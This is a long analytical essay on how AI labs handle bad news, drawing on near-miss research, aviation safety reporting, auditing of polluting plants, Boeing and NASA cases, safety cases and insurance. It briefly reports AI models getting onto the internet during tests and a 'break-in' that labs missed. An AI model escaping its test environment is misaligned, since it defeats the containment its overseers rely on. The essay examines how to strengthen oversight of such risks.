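The same uncertainty applies to counseling and leave for people under strain, such as the staff of Britain's AI Security Institute. Employers have good reason to offer these for people's health, but their effect on judgment could depend on how they relieve the strain. An engineer who has learned to tolerate her fear may be more willing to read a frightening test report, but if she feels better because someone has persuaded her the danger is small, her estimates may get worse.

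## How can bad news change a decision?

An accurate warning is useless if it never reaches anyone who can act on it. One team at OpenAI saw models get onto the internet in May 2026, but the people who led the response to the July break-in didn't know about it. If a warning has to go through three people, and each has a 70% chance of passing it on, it reaches the top only 34% of the time. A second, independent route of the same length would raise that to 57%. A warning that arrives can still have no effect if the person in charge mistakes it for good news.

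### Near misses that look like successes

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate the manager of a space project. The manager's decisions led to success in one version of the story, to failure in another, and to a near miss in a third, where luck helped prevent failure. People rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and clearly higher than after a failure.

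Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people do. Participants operating an imaginary Mars rover had to decide whether to drive on when a severe storm was forecast. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. According to a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen, the storm had a 40% chance of wrecking the rover's wheels. About three-quarters of the group that knew the rover had survived earlier storms chose to drive, compared with 13% of the others.

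The people who took more risk felt safer with the same estimated probability of failure, and had not necessarily lowered that estimate. A release team could likewise put the risk of a serious failure at 8% both before and after a lucky escape, but find that risk easier to accept afterwards. A lab that checked only its staff's probability estimates would miss this change.

Near misses can sometimes be reasonable grounds for reassurance. Sandman (2014), in *Interpreting Near Misses*, points out that people who don't know how often a near miss turns into an accident can learn something from each one that doesn't. Suppose engineers at a chemical plant think it equally likely that a pressure surge causes an explosion one time in 10 or one time in 100. After 20 surges without an explosion, they should lower the probability of the higher risk from 50% to about 13%. But after one surge they should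 lower it only to about 48%, and that surge may be the first sign that the tank can overload at all. A first near miss should therefore usually alarm people more than it reassures them. AI labs also have less reason than the plant's engineers to be reassured by a long series of near misses without an accident, because the labs keep replacing the model.

The way a near miss is described also affects how much risk people take. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, studied decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People took more risk when they saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that didn't occur, and less when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. But Sandman reports that people who heard the alarming version were only about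 as cautious as people who had heard of no near miss, which suggests that the alarming description only removed the false comfort of a near miss.

Leaders may be able to make their staff more alert to near misses. *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014) reports three studies in which business students and NASA managers and contractors received subtle reminders of their accountability, the project's importance or the need to avoid risk. The reminders made them examine near misses more critically, though this doesn't show that they went on to prevent any accidents.

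Records from real airlines show a similar pattern. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) analyzed American carriers from 1990 to 2007, comparing each airline with itself over time so that lasting differences between airlines couldn't explain the results. Airlines became safer after accidents, including other companies' accidents, and after near misses that were obviously dangerous. They did not improve after near misses without a clear sign of danger. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that the useful near misses belonged to a recognized category that had caused accidents before. Frontier AI labs have few such categories, so if the same pattern holds, they would be slow to learn from anything new.

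### How aviation collects bad news

In December 1974, a TWA jet flew into a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly escaped the same accident six weeks earlier, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA's.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, started a reporting program in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The pilots' union explained that the agency couldn't be the one to receive reports because it could also punish the people who filed them. In April 1976 the FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots' licenses, to run the system.

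The Aviation Safety Reporting System works like this:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else involved in aviation sends NASA an account of something that seemed unsafe, including their own mistakes.
2. NASA's analysts read it, contact the reporter if they need more detail, and then remove names and other identifying information.
3. If the hazard is urgent, they send an alert to people who can fix it. They also put reports in a public database and publish lessons from them.
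4. If the FAA later finds that the reporter broke a rule, it waives the penalty under certain conditions. The violation must have been unintentional, and NASA lists two more: the person reported it within 10 days and had no violation in the previous five years.

The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents, but many pilots still report partly to protect themselves, so self-interest encourages disclosure. The system received about 400 reports a month at first, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, and now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, according to NASA's newsletter for the system, *CALLBACK*.

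By September 2017, NASA had received about 1,485,000 reports and issued about 6,350 urgent alerts, or one for every 234 reports. The other reports can still reveal patterns that no single pilot would notice.

Flying has become much safer since 1976, but it is hard to tell how much the confidential reporting system contributed. Airlines also got better aircraft, training and collision warnings in those years, and no randomized trial compared airlines with and without the system. The finding that airlines learn from only some near misses suggests that collecting reports of them plausibly helps but isn't enough.

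The number of reports is a poor measure of safety. The management researcher Amy Edmondson studied eight hospital units and found in 1996 that better-led units had more recorded medication errors. She concluded that their nurses were probably more willing to report mistakes, not more likely to make them. Howell, Burns and colleagues found no clear link between an English hospital's reporting rate and its mortality (*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, 2015). A lab that promised to halve its reported incidents might do so by making its staff afraid to report them.

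Automatic monitoring avoids that problem, but its results still need interpretation. Georgetown University describes a month of surveillance at four American airports in which no aircraft collided on the taxiways. Atlanta had 21 cases in which aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision, and Memphis had five. But Atlanta was much busier, so its rate was about 8 per 100,000 encounters between aircraft, compared with 30 in Memphis. Even the rate doesn't show whether an airport is careless or its controllers are skilled at handling aircraft close together.

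Someone also has to act on the reports. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* (2025) cites an earlier study in which only 3% of reported hospital incidents came with written recommendations to prevent a repeat. Kroll and colleagues give the older example of the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that injured and killed patients in the 1980s. Operators and regulators discounted early incidents because they were too confident in the machine's design.

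Barkett and colleagues recommend a version of the aviation system for AI, in which people can report problems anonymously and without punishment. Its main lesson for a lab is that staff should be able to report to someone who doesn't decide their pay and has no deadline to meet. Companies could also use a shared system to warn each other. For example, an early report about OpenAI's models might have led Anthropic to check its own hacking tests in June 2026 instead of late July.

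### Feeling safe to speak

A reporting channel is little use if people are afraid to use it. In her best-known study, published in 1999, Edmondson looked at 51 teams at an office furniture manufacturer. She measured *psychological safety*, a shared belief that team members can admit mistakes, ask for help or disagree without the others holding it against them. Teams with more of it did more to learn from their work, for example by seeking feedback and discussing errors. They also performed better, and the learning seemed to explain why psychological safety was linked to performance. Confidence in the team's ability mattered less to learning once she took psychological safety into account.

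A 2017 meta-analysis by Lance Frazier and colleagues, which pooled 136 samples with more than 22,000 people, found that psychological safety was associated with more learning, more information sharing and better performance. Learning and information sharing would help a warning spread through a lab.

Most of this evidence is correlational, however. A team may feel safe because it is doing well, and a good manager may make people both comfortable and effective. Many studies also relied on the same people to report both their feelings and their behavior, so cheerful respondents would rate both highly. The studies usually measured learning and performance, not whether a team judged a danger correctly.

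A team can score high on psychological safety and still be in collective denial. If its members are all optimists, they may truthfully report that nobody has suffered for raising a concern, because nobody has raised one. More psychological safety does not help with every task either. Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli found in 2023 that very high levels were associated with worse performance on routine work, which could matter for jobs such as checking an internet connection before every test.

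Kroll and colleagues list cultures of "no bad news" among the preconditions for disaster that they consider widespread in information technology. As a remedy, Barkett and colleagues propose giving safety objections formal standing, so that the organization has to record each one, answer it in writing and pass it to someone outside the chain of managers under pressure to ship. Under such a rule, the NASA engineer who never sent his email about Columbia would have needed less courage to object, because filing an objection would have been an ordinary part of the job.

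Objections are also harder to evade when managers have to answer them in writing. A manager can forget a worry she heard in a corridor, but a written answer requires her to give a reason for rejecting it, which someone can check later. However, staff may come to treat written answers as a routine and respond to every objection with the same paragraph.

### Managers who stay worried

Safety researchers call the opposite of self-reassurance *chronic unease*. The psychologist James Reason used the term for a lasting wariness in people who run hazardous plants and treat a year without incidents as a reason to keep looking for problems. Laura Fruhen, Rhona Flin and Ronald McLeod reviewed the idea in 2014 and described five parts of it: vigilance, a tendency to worry, pessimism, flexible thinking and "requisite imagination", the ability to picture how things might go wrong.

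Chronic unease is supposed to make managers notice more, which seems to conflict with a simple theory in which anxiety leads to denial. The two ideas are compatible if, as in Witte's model, fear leads to denial mainly when people can't reduce the danger. A plant manager who worries about a valve can send someone to inspect it. On this view, a lab would benefit more from uneasy managers if they had the authority and budget to investigate.

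Little evidence shows that chronic unease makes plants safer. Fruhen and Flin later interviewed senior managers about it, but managers who call themselves wary may be describing how they would like to be. A good test would measure managers' unease when they start at a plant, then compare leaks and equipment failures over the following years at plants of similar age and type. It would also have to count false alarms, because a manager who worries about everything may exhaust the staff, who then stop listening.

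### Deciding when to stop before seeing the result

The evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers proposed a minimum launch temperature of 53°F. The NASA manager Lawrence Mulloy objected that the eve of a launch was a terrible time to invent new launch criteria. His complaint was partly fair. Everyone knew by then which answer would stop the launch, so they were arguing about the limit and the launch at once. If NASA had set the same limit a year earlier, the engineers would only have had to check the temperature against it.

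A limit set in advance works by removing choices that people could otherwise make after seeing the result. Suppose a lab has four reasonable tests for a dangerous ability, and a model that has the ability still has a 20% chance of passing each one by luck. If the lab names one test beforehand, the model has a 20% chance of getting through. If the staff can run all four and then argue that whichever one it passed was the most realistic, that chance rises to 59% (1 − 0.8⁴, if the results are independent). This can happen without anyone lying, because the staff have four chances to find a justification they can believe.

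Medical research provides some evidence that it matters to choose the measure of success in advance. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large heart disease trials funded by one American institute. Researchers reported that the treatment worked in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000, but in only two of the 25 published after 2000, when they had to register their main outcome in advance. Better standard care or less promising treatments may explain part of the drop, but researchers had clearly lost some freedom to pick their best result as the main one.

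A useful stopping rule has to specify the test, the number that counts as failing, who checks it and what happens next. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that AI companies' published policies seldom do this. The policies often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no stated way to measure them. Most also used phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development, and left unclear who would make the final decision.

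Stelling and colleagues recommend setting limits in pairs, one for the danger, such as how much a model helps a novice make a weapon, and one for the safeguards, such as how often attackers get past the filter. If the danger reaches a set level, the safeguards must reach a matching level, or the company pauses. The engineer with four unclear test answers would then have less room to interpret them favorably, as long as the rule also covered how to count unclear answers.

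### How the labs changed their limits

Several labs loosened their rules in 2025 and 2026, often because of what other companies might do.

| Lab and date | What changed | The lab's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Wrote that whether it adopted its planned protections might depend on whether others did | Protections at one company do little for society if rivals don't have them |
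| OpenAI, April 2025 | Allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | The level of risk in the world would already have changed |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safety measures fell behind its models | A pause by one careful company could leave less careful ones in the lead |

OpenAI said it would make the adjustment only after confirming that the risks had really changed, announcing the adjustment publicly, and judging that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. In the same revision, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk and wrote that it would handle the problem through other policies.

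Anthropic's change was larger because its pause commitment had been the center of its safety policy since 2023. Besides competition, the company said that tests often left it unclear whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that no company could achieve some of the strongest protections alone. It replaced the promise with separate lists of what it would do by itself and what it thought the whole industry should do, along with regular public reports on risk. It still expected to delay development if it was both leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant.

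These reasons may be good. A company that wrote a threshold in 2023 knew much less about AI than it does now. If scores on a quiz about viruses turn out to be a poor predictor of whether someone can grow one, a rule that stops any model scoring above 50% will stop harmless models, and staff will come to despise the rules. The argument about rivals can also be right, as long as the careful lab doesn't speed up the race too much.

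But people who had talked themselves into going ahead would think of the same reasons. Barkett and colleagues would expect a lab whose standards were slipping to give reasons that refer to competitors. Those reasons also depend on the lab being right that it is more careful than its rivals. Stelling and colleagues warn that if each company measures its risk against its competitors', the standards of the whole industry can fall together.

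The timing of a rule change can help show whether a company has learned something or is just lowering its standards. In May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 security measures, Anthropic narrowed the set of insiders those measures had to protect against. The narrower standard may have been more sensible. But a company that changes a rule just before applying it can't easily show that it did so because the rule was flawed and not because the release was near. It could avoid this suspicion by applying the old rule to the current model and the new rule only to later ones. Staff could also ask whether they would have made the same change if the model had easily met the old rule.

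A loose rule doesn't always lead to a reckless decision. OpenAI stopped some training in August 2026 despite the leeway its 2025 policy gave it. But that pause shows only what its leaders chose that time, and outsiders could not have predicted it from the policy.

Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened commitments without clear justification, and that outsiders couldn't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat when there was no record of changes. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, partly addresses this. A large developer that materially changes its safety framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, though the law doesn't require the justification to be good.

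### Legal protection and written policy

SB 53 also bars AI companies from punishing employees whose job involves assessing or managing critical safety risks for making certain reports. These employees may report that the company has violated SB 53, or that a catastrophic risk has created a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and inform directors and officers every quarter.

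The quarterly reports are the part most likely to change a decision, because they give a warning a second way to reach the company's leaders. But the law protects only reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company with authority over the matter, not reports to journalists or outside testers. The three people OpenAI let go in the fall of 2026 had allegedly given sensitive details to an outside testing group. The law also leaves out contractors and most employees who don't work on safety, although an engineer on another team may be the one who notices an open connection.

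Its rules on incidents are narrow too. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's emergency office within 15 days, but the definition mostly requires that someone has been hurt, so it would exclude most of the near misses that a system like aviation's exists to collect.

Some labs have published policies for raising concerns. OpenAI did so in 2024, after the news site Vox reported that departing employees could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company. In summer 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found that OpenAI was the only company it graded that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Anthropic's safety policy allows anonymous reports that the company is breaking the policy.

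Stelling and colleagues tried to measure how far such commitments go. They graded 12 companies' safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. On risk culture, which includes whether leaders set an example and staff can speak up, eight of the 12 scored 10% or less. Seven scored zero on involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to an executive in charge of risk.

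A score of 10% means that a company's framework contained very little about risk culture, and doesn't measure how willing its staff are to object. A company could score badly because it never described its excellent culture, or score well for a well-written framework while its staff were afraid to speak up. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that documents may not reflect what companies do, that they assessed whether commitments were present rather than how good they were, and that scoring involved judgment. They also used a benchmark that members of their own organization, SaferAI, had helped to write. The scores predate Anthropic's 2026 revision.

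A lab could check how it handles warning signs, much as companies send their own staff fake phishing emails. A small group would plant realistic but harmless signs, such as a test record showing an unexpected internet connection, and measure how many reached someone with the power to stop the test and how long they took. If staff noticed most of the signs but few reached that person, the lab would know that its problem was in what happens after people notice danger, rather than in how they perceive it.

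## Do outside auditors and written safety cases correct builders' optimism?

Outside auditors haven't spent years building the system they judge, so they have less reason than its builders to want it to be safe. But the company usually chooses and pays them, which gives them a different reason to conclude that it is safe. The best evidence on how much this conflict of interest matters comes from a study of factories in India.

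### Auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, many of the most polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports it to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants over two years. They randomly chose about half of the plants for a reform with four parts:

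1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, or about $900.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched these "backchecks". The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

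The other plants kept choosing and paying their own auditors. The researchers also had staff from the colleges repeat readings at some of these plants. The auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for one important air pollutant, but the repeat readings showed that 59% were over it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit. Many of the false figures were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention.

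The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. About six months after the last audits, the plants it covered also had average pollution 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Capping a few extreme readings shrinks this difference to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them.

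Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts of the reform together, so they can't say how much each contributed. The pollution that auditors reported jumped at the start of the second year, when the bonuses for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution at the reformed plants, so the reform didn't work just by attracting more honest firms.

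Gujarat's older safeguards had not been enough. The state already certified auditors, could ban them for false reports, and barred them from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

The experiment is stronger evidence about lying than about optimism. Under the old system, plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, well below the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors had probably made up their figures. Still, a flat fee from a central fund removes the auditor's financial reason to prefer one answer, whether she would otherwise have lied or persuaded herself that the answer was true.

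A lab could use backchecks for only some of what an auditor examines. A second team could check whether a test environment has an internet connection, or repeat 200 attacks on a filter, but nobody can measure the chance of a catastrophe this way. The regulator in Gujarat could also punish plants. In the year before the experiment, it had cut off the utilities of about 10% of them at least once, so a truthful report could be expensive for a plant.

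### Why an honest auditor may still be too lenient

In 2006, Don Moore, Philip Tetlock, Lloyd Tanlu and Max Bazerman argued that auditors can become biased without being corrupt, through a process they called "moral seduction". An auditor settles one unclear question in the client's favor, then another, and each decision is defensible. She gradually comes to see the accounts as the client does, while sincerely believing she is impartial.

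In an experiment described in 2002, Bazerman, Moore and George Loewenstein gave 139 professional auditors five ambiguous accounting cases. They asked half to imagine that the company whose accounts they were reviewing had hired them, and the other half to imagine that a different company doing business with it had hired them. Those who imagined working for the company under review were about 30% more likely to conclude that its accounts followed the rules. Nobody paid them to reach that conclusion, so even an imaginary client may be enough to affect an auditor's judgment. But their answers had no consequences, and auditors might take more care with real accounts.

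Real markets show a similar pattern. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of two credit rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by those companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies seemed to have more business at stake. The difference could come from sincere bias or from deliberate favors to clients.

Auditors have a reason to resist their clients, since an auditor's reputation is worth more than any single fee. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after approving Enron's accounts. But the partners in charge of a large account may depend heavily on that client, even if the firm doesn't.

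Letting a lab choose its auditor can make audits optimistic even if every auditor is unbiased. Suppose the true risk of a serious failure is 8%, and five honest auditors would estimate it at 4%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 12%. The lab must stop if its auditor's estimate is 5% or more. If it can guess roughly what each auditor would say, it can hire the one who would say 4%. If someone else assigns the auditor at random, the lab has a one in five chance of getting that auditor.

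### Boeing's own inspectors

The FAA has long let employees of aircraft manufacturers do some of its safety certification, because they know the aircraft and the agency has too few experts of its own. This arrangement can go wrong, as it did with Boeing's 737 MAX.

Barkett and colleagues trace the 737 MAX's problems to competition with Airbus. Boeing modified its existing 737 because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new plane, and could spare airlines the cost of training pilots in simulators. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the nose down. During development, Boeing gave MCAS more power and let it rely on a single sensor. In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor data triggered MCAS on two flights that crashed, killing 346 people in total.

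A US House committee reported in September 2020 that a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test had taken more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and had described the result as catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds, and the committee found no evidence that the company had told the FAA about the test. In a 2016 survey of Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA, 39% reported feeling potentially undue pressure.

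FAA managers also overruled their own specialists on the 737 MAX. The specialists wanted better protection for the rudder cables in case an engine broke apart in flight, but the managers accepted Boeing's design. This dispute was not about MCAS.

The FAA did not always underestimate the danger. After the first crash, its analysts calculated that without a fix, MCAS could cause as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. Because the estimate covered thousands of planes over several decades, officials could hope that the fix would arrive before the next crash. A more accurate estimate would not necessarily have changed their decision.

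It's also unclear how much of Boeing's conduct was optimism. Boeing had promised one airline a discount of $1 million per plane if the airline's pilots needed simulator training, which gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS. In a 2021 agreement to settle a criminal charge, it admitted that two of its own pilots had deceived the FAA about the software. The case is therefore clearer evidence for independent inspection than for any theory of self-reassurance. Airline safety had also improved for decades under delegated certification, so letting a company's engineers do some of the checking doesn't always lead to disaster.

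### What a safety case contains, and how it can mislead

Regulators of some dangerous industries ask for a *safety case*, a written argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It starts with a claim, such as that a model won't give criminals significant help with weapons, then divides it into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. According to Stelling and colleagues, safety cases for frontier AI usually rely on three types of argument: that the model lacks a dangerous ability, that safeguards would prevent harm even if it had one, or that it is unlikely to attempt anything harmful.

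A safety case can help reviewers find assumptions that builders have overlooked. Suppose a lab has three safeguards, each of which stops 90% of attacks. If they fail independently, only one attack in 1,000 will get past all three. If the same attacks defeat all three, one in 10 will. A reviewer who sees "one in 1,000" in a safety case can ask for evidence that the safeguards fail independently.

People who have to argue that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. In September 2006, a British military plane, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan after refueling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had produced a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have exposed the design flaws behind the fire. Instead, the people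 responsible had treated the work as paperwork because they assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after about 30 years of flying.

The Nimrod's safety case also had an independent adviser, the defense company QinetiQ. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had supported BAE's work without reading the reports. BAE had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, so a reader could have seen that much of the analysis was unfinished.

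Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that safety cases invite confirmation bias. Kunda's research on motivated reasoning makes this plausible. Leveson recommended that engineers look for ways a system could be unsafe instead of trying to prove it safe. She also found little systematic evidence that safety cases make systems safer. Haddon-Cave suggested calling them "risk cases", although a new name alone would change little.

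A lab could also pay reviewers for each flaw they find in a safety case, and plant some errors itself to measure what share they catch. Suppose it plants 10 errors, and the reviewers find 7 of them along with 14 real ones. If the real errors were as easy to find as the planted ones, the safety case originally had about 20 real errors, and about 6 remain. The main risk is that the planted errors are easier to find, which would make the reviewers look more thorough than they are. Paying per flaw might also encourage reviewers to report trivial ones, so the lab should pay more for serious flaws and have someone outside the project judge how serious they are. No experiment like the one in Gujarat appears to have tested this approach on safety cases.

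### Independent engineers and peer reviewers

After losing Columbia, NASA tried to give its safety engineers more independence. The accident board had recommended a technical authority that would control safety requirements and exceptions to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would not be responsible for cost or schedule. NASA set one up in 2005, but reorganized it the following year to work through the engineering departments of its regional centers.

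The clearest sign of a change came in June 2006, when NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both formally recommended against launching the second shuttle flight after the Columbia accident because foam might still break off the fuel tank. The NASA administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. He reasoned that the foam mainly endangered the shuttle and not the crew, who could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The shuttle returned safely. The objections did not stop the launch, but unlike the unsent email about Columbia, they reached the person in charge, and he had to explain his decision.

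The shuttle's later record is weak evidence about whether the reform worked. The shuttle flew 22 more times without losing a crew, but two orbiters had been lost in the first 113 flights, and at that rate there was already about a two-thirds chance of completing the next 22 without a loss. NASA also redesigned parts of the fuel tank and began inspecting the shuttle in orbit, which may also have made the flights safer.

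After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants. Its teams, which include staff from other companies' plants, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The grades are confidential, but the institute shares them with the industry's chief executives at a private meeting. A bad grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

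In his 1994 book on the institute, the political scientist Joseph Rees called the nuclear companies "hostages of each other" because a disaster at one plant could turn the public against all of them. A shared fate can encourage denial in Bénabou's model, but these companies could reduce one another's mistakes, which gave them a reason to look for those mistakes.

Reactors did become more reliable. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the 2000s. Peer review doesn't explain all of the improvement, because the federal regulator also became stricter in this period and every shutdown costs a company money. Peer review also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the top of the reactor that neither peer reviewers nor federal inspectors had noticed. Acid had eaten through about six inches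 of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining.

AI labs could adopt something similar. Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025. But many nuclear companies had local monopolies when they founded the institute, so they had little to lose by helping one another. AI labs compete for the same customers and have secrets to protect. A lab might also be too harsh on a rival, or two labs might agree to be lenient with each other.

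### Who will audit the AI labs?

Outsiders already review some of the labs' safety arguments. Anthropic asked METR to review its 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but disagreed with parts of the argument. This kind of review can catch weak reasoning but not a missing fact. For example, a reviewer could have found the break-in that Anthropic missed in January 2026 only by searching the test records.

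Governments also test models. In May 2026, the US government agreed with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The labs don't pay government testers, but under voluntary agreements the testers still depend on the labs for access.

In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments. Deadlines followed in December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aims to have an independent board committee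 meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

The companies therefore have much more control over their auditors than the reformed plants in Gujarat did.

| | Gujarat's reform | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | Researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | A central fund, at a flat rate | The company, as the auditor's client |
| Who checks the auditor | Independent colleges, without warning | Nobody named in the announced commitments |
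| Who acts on a bad report | A regulator that can close the plant | The company's safety team, with oversight from its board committee |

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who may serve as an auditor, what counts as independence or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's safety controls and then judge them. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the companies can define the scope of their own oversight. An auditor's contract will thus largely determine what she may see and whether the company may dismiss her for an unwelcome finding.

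Desai runs a company that sells AI audits, so she would benefit from strict rules about who is qualified. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor, argues that rules would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. He has a similar interest, but evidence from Gujarat supports his argument, since plants there could buy an audit for less than an honest one would cost.

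The accord could still help. An auditor hired by a board committee that doesn't answer to the chief executive would be more independent than one hired by the team whose model she is judging. The six companies could go further by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the commitments binding. If it does, it could require this arrangement.

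### Could insurers correct a lab's optimism?

An insurer loses money if it underestimates a risk, so it has a reason to be realistic. Suppose an accident would cost a lab $10 billion, and the lab puts the yearly chance of one at 0.1% when the evidence supports 1%. A safeguard that costs $30 million a year would halve the risk. The lab thinks this would save it only $5 million a year on average, so it declines. If the lab has to buy full insurance from a company that believes the 1% figure, it will pay at least $100 million a year, and the safeguard will cut that by $50 million. The lab then has good reason to buy the safeguard, even if it still thinks the insurer overestimates the risk.

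But the lab wouldn't choose to buy this insurance, because it thinks the coverage is worth only $10 million. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance could make frontier AI safer only if governments required it and designed the requirement carefully. Trout recommends a specialized insurer, ideally a mutual (a company owned by its customers), that would cover a few major developers against catastrophes. He would not let a lab meet the requirement through an insurer it alone owns. American reactor owners already have a mutual insurer, which takes the peer reviewers' grades into account.

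Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he says it didn't fund this research. He also acknowledges the case against insurance. A company with coverage has less to lose from an accident and may take less care. Insurers have sometimes charged too little to win customers, or encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information. Competition between insurers can also bring back the optimism that insurance was supposed to correct, because the insurer with the lowest estimate of the risk can offer the lowest price.

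Insurance is least useful for the worst disasters. Insurers have no past AI catastrophes to base prices on, and none could pay for the damage many builders fear. A lab that expects a disaster to bankrupt everyone, including its insurer, has no reason to care what the insurer charges.

### Do outsiders know enough?

The most serious objection to outside review is that the best experts on frontier AI work at the labs. Barkett and colleagues concede that people learn to evaluate these systems mainly by building them, so the gap in expertise between the labs and outsiders widens every year. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, adds that the systems are changing faster than auditors' methods. An auditor who knows too little could miss a danger or delay a safe model by raising a false alarm.

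Many of the labs' known mistakes didn't take rare expertise to find, though. An auditor can check whether a test environment has an internet connection, whether anyone reads the test records, and whether a warning from one team reached the next team. Hugging Face noticed the July break-in before OpenAI did. Outsiders can also hire people who have left the labs, although those people may still own shares in them or have friends there.

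Access may be harder to fix than expertise, because the labs control it. They have legitimate reasons to limit it, since an auditor with close access to a model could leak it or its dangerous abilities. Auditors could work on the labs' own secure computers, as long as they can publish their conclusions without the labs' approval. Barkett and colleagues want evaluators who don't depend on the labs for access or funding. They cite the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes independently of the FAA and publishes its findings in full. But the board investigates mainly after accidents, and an AI auditor would have to act before one.

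An auditor with poor access could make the optimism worse. If she reads only the lab's summary, she is in MacKenzie's certainty trough with its managers, too far from the testing to see its uncertainties, and her approval may reassure them further. She would learn more by choosing some of the raw test records herself, without warning, and asking the engineers in private which figures they trust least.
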